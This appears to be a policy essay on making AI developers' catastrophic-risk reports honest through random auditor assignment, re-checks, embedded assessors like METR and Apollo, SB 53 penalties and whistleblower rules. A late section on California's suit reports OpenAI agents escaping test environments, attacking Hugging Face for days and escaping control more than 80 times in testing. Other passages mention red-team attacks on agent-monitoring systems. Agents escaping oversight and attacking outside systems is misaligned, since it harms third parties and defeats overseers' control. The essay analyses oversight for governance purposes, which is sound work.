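The experiment can't show which of the four parts worked, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the accuracy bonuses helped in the second year, but it doesn't come from random assignment. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting better auditors.

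Fees and re-checks probably work best together. Suppose A hints that it will give an assessor future contracts worth $2m to her if she reports a risk of 2% when she believes it is 3%. The pool re-checks 20% of reports, and a re-check would catch her. She would then lose her place on the pool's list of assessors, which is worth $5m to her. Her expected loss is $1m, so she takes the offer. The pool can deter her by re-checking more than 40% of reports, or by paying enough to make the place worth more than $10m. If nobody re-checks her work, no fee is high enough to deter her. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospitals in Buenos Aires which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when there was a reasonable chance of an audit.

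Random assignment helps even when every assessor is honest. Suppose four honest assessors would give independent estimates of the risk of A's model, each with a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of one percentage point. If A can guess from their past work who will give the lowest figure, and hires that assessor, the estimate will average about 2%, compared with 3% under random assignment.

The Gujarat auditors had an easier job than anyone assessing AI, because a second laboratory could sample the same pipe and compare the result with a legal limit. As Cotra points out, AI companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in part that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Two careful assessors could read the same evidence and disagree about whether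 it justifies those words.

An AI developer also writes the standard it is assessed against. Anthropic, for example, updated its threshold for automated AI research between its February and August reports, whereas a plant in Gujarat could not revise the legal limit for its waste water. A pool should set the thresholds itself and let members propose changes only for later assessments.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

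In its February report, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed this part of the report in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate.

Much of the argument rested on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, its coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also pointed out that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's original evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

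A pass or fail would have hidden this distinction, which matters to a pool because a developer that reaches the right answer by a weak method may get the next one wrong. METR also expected Anthropic to revise its report, so it published an updated review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, alongside the original. It told readers to refer to the original, which covered what Anthropic had first submitted. A pool should likewise keep first drafts, because a corrected report doesn't show what the developer would have said without an auditor.

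Anthropic's August report was less reassuring. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its best tests. It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards. These admissions went against Anthropic's commercial interest, so they deserve some weight.

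METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the pace of research. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

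The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to 2. If an estimate of 1.97 has a typical error of 0.3 in either direction, there is a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic would have put the chance lower, since it thought its estimate was probably too high, but readers of the public version could not tell that there was much doubt. METR could find this fault because Anthropic had stated a number, whereas it could not have calculated that "very unlikely" should have been "unlikely".

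METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out almost three months after Anthropic's August report. A pool that decides on releases would need the auditor's answer before it decides, and delay matters more when research is speeding up. If research is moving twice as fast as before, a three-month review misses what used to be six months of progress.

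### What Anthropic let METR publish

METR's publication rights changed between October and November. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. But the review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the risk report.

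For the two reviews of 5 November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

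METR published everything it wrote under the stricter terms but much less of its evidence under the looser ones, because the looser terms had let it see more. A pool can't judge an assessor's freedom by counting redactions, since an assessor with little access has little for the company to redact.

METR had deep access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. But METR relied on records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. An auditor in Gujarat who worked this way would have interviewed the engineers and read the plant's logbook without taking a sample.

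Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on a combined index of many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

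This uncertainty makes the redactions more of a problem. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. A reader who doubts that figure can examine the index, but not most of the evidence that METR found more persuasive. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that could help its competitors move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's reason for removing the details is a good one. If METR had published exactly how Anthropic doubled its pace, rivals could have copied the method, which would have made the race more dangerous.

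On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended S-1 securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Either kind of evidence is enough under its policy. The company accepted a conclusion that was bad for its image without conceding that its July models had crossed the threshold or that its August report had been wrong.

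Cotra, who works at METR, had already read the evidence differently. In a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), she wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. So the company and a member of the auditor's staff agreed that the threshold no longer lay ahead, but disagreed about why. Outsiders can't settle that disagreement without the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggests that Congress should ask to see the full report.

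### What the redactions mean for a pool of rivals

Evidence of how quickly a developer's research is accelerating may also show its competitors how to accelerate theirs, so the members of a pool can't simply exchange this evidence. They need an intermediary to read everything, as METR did in its four-company pilot, and they have to trust what the intermediary tells them.

But a developer with something to hide can give the same reason for redacting it. Suppose an assessor makes 100 findings, of which 20 are alarming. Competitors could profit from 60 of the findings, including 12 of the alarming ones. A developer that redacts only those 60 leaves 40 for the other members to read, 8 of them alarming. A developer that also redacts the remaining 8 alarming findings leaves 32, none of them alarming. The other members see 60 redactions in one case and 68 in the other. Unless they know how many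 alarming findings to expect, they can't tell which developer they are dealing with.

The assessor can tell immediately, because she has seen all 100. The pool should therefore let her state, for each important redaction, whether the missing evidence makes the model look safer or more dangerous. It should also have a second assessor read the full file, which would be a modest version of Gujarat's re-checks and reveal nothing more to rivals. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about half a person-year, so even at $1m per person-year a pool could repeat the entire assessment for about $0.5m, a trivial cost compared with a release worth $9bn.

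A re-check that tests something directly is better still. METR's *Updates* list two such tests from 2026. In March a METR employee published the results of a three-week attack on Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. In October METR reported a similar attack on OpenAI's monitoring, carried out with someone from Redwood Research. Both found previously unknown weaknesses. The outcome of such an attack doesn't depend on how confident the developer is in its own monitoring.

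### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. It began with METR on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic wanted embedded assessors to understand its systems as well as its own staff did. It also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

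Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space, and nearly the same tools as its risk team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. It also waived any veto over their published risk analyses.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September too, but the programme OpenAI announced on 16 November is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with its own subject: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR, for instance, is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and may set its own priorities there.

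Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and review selected safety tests. Transluce writes that this is "not comparable" to an employee's access. It is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction would be the most damaging one for a pool, which has to decide about models before their release. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company will at least see them.

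| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | METR's acceleration assessment at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | The plant | A lottery | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | METR, with free use of Anthropic's models | Transluce, with free computing and workspace |
| What the assessor can see | The plant, on three one-day visits | The same | Internal records and staff interviews | A few models and selected tests and records |
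| What the company can keep from the public | Whatever a friendly auditor leaves out | Little | Any non-public information | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
| Who acts on a bad finding | The regulator, which barely read the reports | The regulator | Anthropic | OpenAI and its board committee |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer, four-month project in which six people will examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the project's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo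 may say so.

Conversations with staff are also restricted. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

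Investigators found the evidence of Deutsche Bank's LIBOR manipulation in messages of this kind. An assessor who can read a developer's test results but not its messages could miss an instruction to find a lower number.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Its head of frontier assurance said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce expects broader access in a follow-up in early 2027. But on 4 December, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Nightingale's researchers thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

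Neither METR nor Transluce accepts payment from the companies, which removes the most obvious flaw of the old Gujarat system. METR can afford this because it raised commitments of about $71m in the six months to August 2026. But assessors can also depend on companies for access, as METR did in its four-company pilot. An assessor that might accept a takeover offer from a developer also has a strong reason to stay on good terms with it. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn, and that Goodfire declined.

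### The White House pledge beside the old Gujarat system

The White House Accord commits six companies to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Each company picks its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. In some respects the pledge is weaker than the Gujarat system, which failed. Audits there were compulsory, the state certified the auditors, and every report went to a regulator that could close the plant. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. A company can also meet the deadline by signing a contract on the last day, before its auditor has examined anything.

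OpenAI presents its November programme as fulfilling the accord, and Mowshowitz considers that plausible. If the programme does fulfil it, a company can keep the pledge while deciding which models its auditors see, which employees they may speak to freely and which results they may publish.

The pledge could still lead to something better, because it gives auditors access to developers. A pool could then take over choosing and paying the auditors. Developers would approve a list of auditors in advance on security grounds. For each model, the pool would pick an auditor from the list at random and pay them from a fund that every member contributes to. No member could veto a report. If an auditor found that a model had crossed a threshold, the pool would hold the model until a second auditor had checked the finding, so that an unfavorable finding would have a consequence the developer could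 not negotiate away.

The main obstacle to random assignment is the shortage of assessors. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few other organisations have comparable experience. A lottery among three or four assessors would often pick the one the developer would have chosen anyway, and a re-check by people who trained with the original assessors may repeat the same mistake. The fund would have to pay for training new assessors before random assignment could do much good.

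## Setting legal penalties for false statements about catastrophic risk

An auditor can expose a false statement, but usually only a court or a regulator can penalize the developer for it. A penalty deters a lie if its size, multiplied by the chance that someone catches the developer and proves the case, exceeds the gain from lying. In the earlier example, developer A gains $6bn by reporting a risk of 2% when it believes the risk is 3%. If A puts that chance at 10%, the penalty has to exceed $60bn, which is about eleven months of Anthropic's revenue at its August 2026 pace.

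Taking away the profit isn't enough to deter A. A would have a 90% chance of keeping its $6bn, so it would still expect to gain $5.4bn by lying.

Courts also make mistakes. If they wrongly penalise an honest developer 2% of the time, honesty lowers the chance of a penalty by only eight percentage points. The penalty then has to exceed $75bn, and an honest developer should expect to lose $1.5bn to wrong judgments.

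One clear advantage of punishing lies over scoring forecasts is that nobody has to wait for a catastrophe. A prosecutor can prove a lie from emails and test records while the company still exists and can pay.

### What California's law prohibits

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, an AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law calls them frontier developers, or large frontier developers if they and their affiliates had revenue above $500m in the previous calendar year.

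No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its own published safety framework. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The ban has no exception for private statements, so its wording covers a report to a pool.

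The law exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A developer must meet both conditions, so the exemption doesn't cover a sincere estimate that ignores half the test results, or a defensible estimate that nobody at the company believes. But the exemption matters only after the state has shown that the statement was false or misleading, and the LIBOR prosecutions in the United States failed at that step.

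The maximum penalty is $1m per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that an earlier draft set the maximum at $10m and had no good-faith exemption. Even if the state were certain to win, it would have to prove 6,000 violations to cancel A's $6bn gain. A developer that repeated one false estimate in every document it published would commit perhaps a dozen violations. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that breaks the ban faces no penalty under it.

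Other parts of SB 53 would help a pool more than the fine would. A developer that redacts part of a published document, for instance to protect trade secrets, generally has to describe what it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years. An investigator can then compare what the developer published with what it knew.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. An earlier draft of the law would have made the assessments public, but the summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, so a developer could give the state one account and its rivals another. A pool can prevent this by requiring each member to share the same summaries on the day it sends them to the state.

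The weakest part of SB 53 is its rule on reporting incidents. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state found the July attack on Hugging Face fell short of the reporting threshold. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

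In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to manage and disclose their risks while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. The report recommends that California build its capacity for outside assessment and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Without that information, the state has little chance of noticing a false statement, so the size of the fine hardly matters.

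### New York, the European Union and Congress

New York's RAISE Act originally allowed fines of $10m for a first violation and $30m for later ones. On 27 March 2026 the governor signed an amended version that closely tracks California's law (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). It lowers the maximum fines to $1m and $3m (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). It also prohibits frontier developers from making false or misleading statements (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

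The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15m if that is more, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission has to show only that the provider was negligent, not that it lied. The word "incomplete" also covers a developer that submits only its best test results. But the fine applies only to information the Commission has requested, so it would not cover a false report to a private pool.

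| Law | When fines become available | Highest fine for a first false statement | Gain it cancels at a 10% chance of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | $1m | $0.1m |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1m | $0.1m |
| EU AI Act | August 2026 | about $2bn, if turnover is $65bn | about $0.2bn |

The European fine would roughly cancel the $0.2bn that A could save by misreporting risk to avoid two extra weeks of testing, but only a thirtieth of the $6bn from a release.

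Smaller penalties could work if they fell on individuals. An executive who owns 0.1% of A gains $6m from the false report, so at a 10% chance of proof, a personal penalty above $60m would deter him. A smaller penalty might be enough if he also expected to lose his career. Penalizing individuals would require the pool to have a named person sign each estimate.

Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 provides that it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. A House draft from June 2026 would suspend state laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A Senate draft from September would also override them (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In return, it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI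 law by 16 November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

### When an opinion counts as misleading

The 10% chance of proof may be too high when the statement is only a probability estimate. If a developer claims that its model passed a test it had failed, a prosecutor can produce the test record. But a probability estimate is an opinion, and events rarely refute it. Even after a catastrophe, a court could conclude only that an estimate of 1% had probably been too low, not that the developer had lied.

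In its 2015 *Omnicare* decision, the US Supreme Court explained how an opinion can mislead. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts with drug companies were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug companies, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued.

The court held that a statement of opinion is false if the speaker doesn't hold the opinion, but not merely because the opinion turns out to be wrong. Even a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about how she reached it, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. A company that tells investors "we believe our conduct is lawful" would mislead them if it had never consulted a lawyer, or if it knew that the government disagreed.

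But a company doesn't have to mention every doubt. In the court's example, six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer questions it. The company can leave out the junior lawyer's view, because investors expect some of the evidence behind an opinion to conflict.

The table applies this reasoning to a developer that reports "we believe the risk is 1%".

| What happened inside the company | Status of the statement |
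|---|---|
| The executives who approved it believed 3%, and their messages show it | False |
| The same, but they left no record | False, and almost impossible to prove |
| The chief executive believed 1%, but the assessment team had concluded 3% | Probably misleading, unless the report mentions the team's conclusion |
| The chief executive believed 1%, and nobody had assessed the model | Misleading, because readers would assume that somebody had |
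| Six assessors believed 1% and a junior one believed 3% | Neither false nor misleading |

*Omnicare* interprets securities law. SB 53 uses similar words, so a California court could borrow the reasoning, but it wouldn't have to.

Penalties are hard to apply to a chief executive who overrules the assessment team, because he may sincerely believe that the team is too pessimistic. The pool can avoid arguing about his sincerity by asking the company to report what its assessors estimated. For example, "Our seven assessors' estimates ran from 0.5% to 4%, with a median of 3%" is a statement of fact about seven written records. If the company changes the median to 1%, a prosecutor can prove the statement false with the records alone. The chief executive can still add that he disagrees and explain why.

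### What a developer tells investors

The *Omnicare* rule will apply directly to any AI developer that sells shares to the public. Anthropic was preparing to do so when it amended its S-1 registration statement in November 2026. Once a registration statement takes effect, Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy the shares sue the company over a material misstatement or misleading omission in it, without having to prove that the company intended to deceive them.

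Of these legal risks, having to repay investors comes closest to matching what a developer could gain by lying. Suppose a company worth $965bn sells 5% of its shares, and the price falls by a fifth when investors learn that the company understated a danger. The buyers would lose $9.65bn, and the company might have to repay them. That risk would deter a lie worth $6bn if the chance of losing the case were above 62%. If the chance were 10%, it would deter only lies worth less than about $1bn.

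Securities law protects investors rather than the people a model might harm, so it covers only dangers that matter to the share price. It also penalises companies only for understating a danger. If a company exaggerates one, its shares should rise when the truth comes out, so those who bought them have no loss to recover. Company lawyers therefore favour long, general warnings. A warning such as "our models may cause serious harm" protects the company in court but doesn't help a pool assess the risk.

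Being publicly listed can also distort what a developer tells the pool. If A tells investors that the risk is very low and tells the pool that it is 3%, investors who later sue can use the pool report as evidence. A's lawyers will want the two documents to agree, and A may find it easier to lower the estimate in the pool report than to alarm investors. Keeping pool reports confidential reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it, because a court can order A to produce them.

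### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to make changes and give up any profits from practices he considers risky.

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of its Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that are unlawful under other statutes.

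Bonta objects to several of OpenAI's safety assurances. According to the complaint, the company repeatedly told the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in research environments secure enough to contain them. It also allegedly said that it conducted experimental testing under strict control and constant oversight.

The complaint alleges that these statements misled customers and the public. It also alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in earlier weeks that its agents were escaping the test environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The complaint also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times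 during testing. No court has yet tested these allegations.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals. It is fair to raise other labs' problems when asking who should be sued, but those problems don't affect whether OpenAI's own assurances were accurate.

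The disputed assurances all concern what OpenAI did, not how likely a catastrophe was. A court can check a claim of "constant oversight" against logs that show who was watching the agents and when, but it has no similar way to check "we consider the risk very low". A pool should therefore ask its members for statements about their conduct, such as "we monitored every test run and reviewed every alert within an hour", alongside any probability.

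The Unfair Competition Law's maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, compared with $1m under SB 53, but courts can count violations by the number of people a misleading statement reached. If a court counted 2.4 million Californians, the maximum would be $6bn, though a judge could set a far lower figure.

The complaint also suggests how hard it is to catch a developer. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that is true, a state that can legally demand documents has struggled to learn what happened in a publicly known attack. It would be much less likely to discover that a company had lowered a risk estimate from 3% to 2%.

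### Whether penalties make developers say less

Penalties for false statements may lead developers to make fewer and vaguer statements. "Very low" is legally safer than "1%" because nobody can prove "very low" wrong. Lawyers may also advise staff not to write down estimates, which would remove the records that an *Omnicare* argument depends on. SB 53 allows this, since it requires summaries of risk assessments but no probability.

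This effect grows with the penalty. An honest developer with a 2% chance of a wrongful judgment under SB 53 has an expected loss of $20,000, far too little to deter it from speaking. It has more to fear from the publicity and from other lawsuits that use its statements as evidence. With a $75bn penalty, the expected loss would be $1.5bn, which would give even an honest developer a strong reason to say nothing. Raising the fine alone therefore reduces both lying and the information developers disclose. A better approach is to penalize silence, protect developers who make honest mistakes and catch a larger share of the lies.

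To penalize silence, a rule must specify what each report has to contain. SB 53 applies the same $1m maximum penalty to a missing document as to a false one, so a developer gains nothing under the law by withholding a required report. A pool could also require each report to state a probability, the range of the assessors' estimates, their names and the date. Omitting any of these would be a breach that the pool could prove without showing what anyone believed.

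A pool could protect honest mistakes with a *safe harbour*, a set of conditions under which a statement that proves wrong carries no penalty. An estimate might qualify if named assessors recorded it with their reasons before the release decision, had seen all the required test results, and corrected it promptly when new evidence arrived. It would lose that protection if other records showed that the assessors privately believed a different number. SB 53's good-faith exemption is vaguer, so a lawyer can't be sure in advance that an estimate qualifies.

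Employee reports are the most promising way to catch more lies. Suppose 20 people know that A lowered its estimate, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of coming forward with proof. The chance that at least one does so is about 10%, the figure used to calculate the $60bn penalty. If each person's chance were 5%, the combined chance would rise to 64%, and a penalty of $9.4bn would be enough. That is slightly more than the $9bn A would lose if the pool held back A's next model, which a pool with binding powers could do without going to court.

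SB 53 gives employees some protection. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

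The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility, and the California Legislature's analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes. A finance manager who heard an executive ask for a lower risk figure would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The final version of New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

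SB 53 also limits whom a covered employee can tell and still be protected from retaliation. The list includes the attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over her or over the problem. An industry pool is not on it, so an employee who warned the pool that her company's report was false could lose this protection. Members should promise by contract not to retaliate against anyone who contacts the pool's investigators.

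Protection only limits what an employee loses, and some employees will need a reward before they risk a well-paid career. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the money it collects when the penalties in a case exceed $1m. The penalty for a single violation of SB 53 can't exceed $1m, so a reward scheme with the same threshold would pay nothing for it. Even 1% of a $9.4bn penalty would be $94m. Rewards that large could tempt people to make false accusations or to wait for a small lie to grow before reporting it, so a pool should pay only for records it can authenticate, and pay more for early reports.

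Penalties also have to apply to exaggeration. If a pool punishes only understatement, a developer that believes the risk is 1.5% can report 3% to avoid a penalty, and the higher figure may also delay a rival's model. SB 53 doesn't prevent this because it prohibits false statements about a developer's own models. C could tell the pool that A's model is far more dangerous than C believes without breaking that ban. European law wouldn't help either unless the Commission had asked C for the information.

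A pool would have to fill this gap in its membership agreement by applying the same rule to overstatements and understatements of any model's risk. The same kind of evidence would prove a violation. If C's assessors had recorded 1.5% for A's model and C reported 2.5%, C would owe a penalty, just as A would for reporting 2% when its own assessors had recorded 3%.
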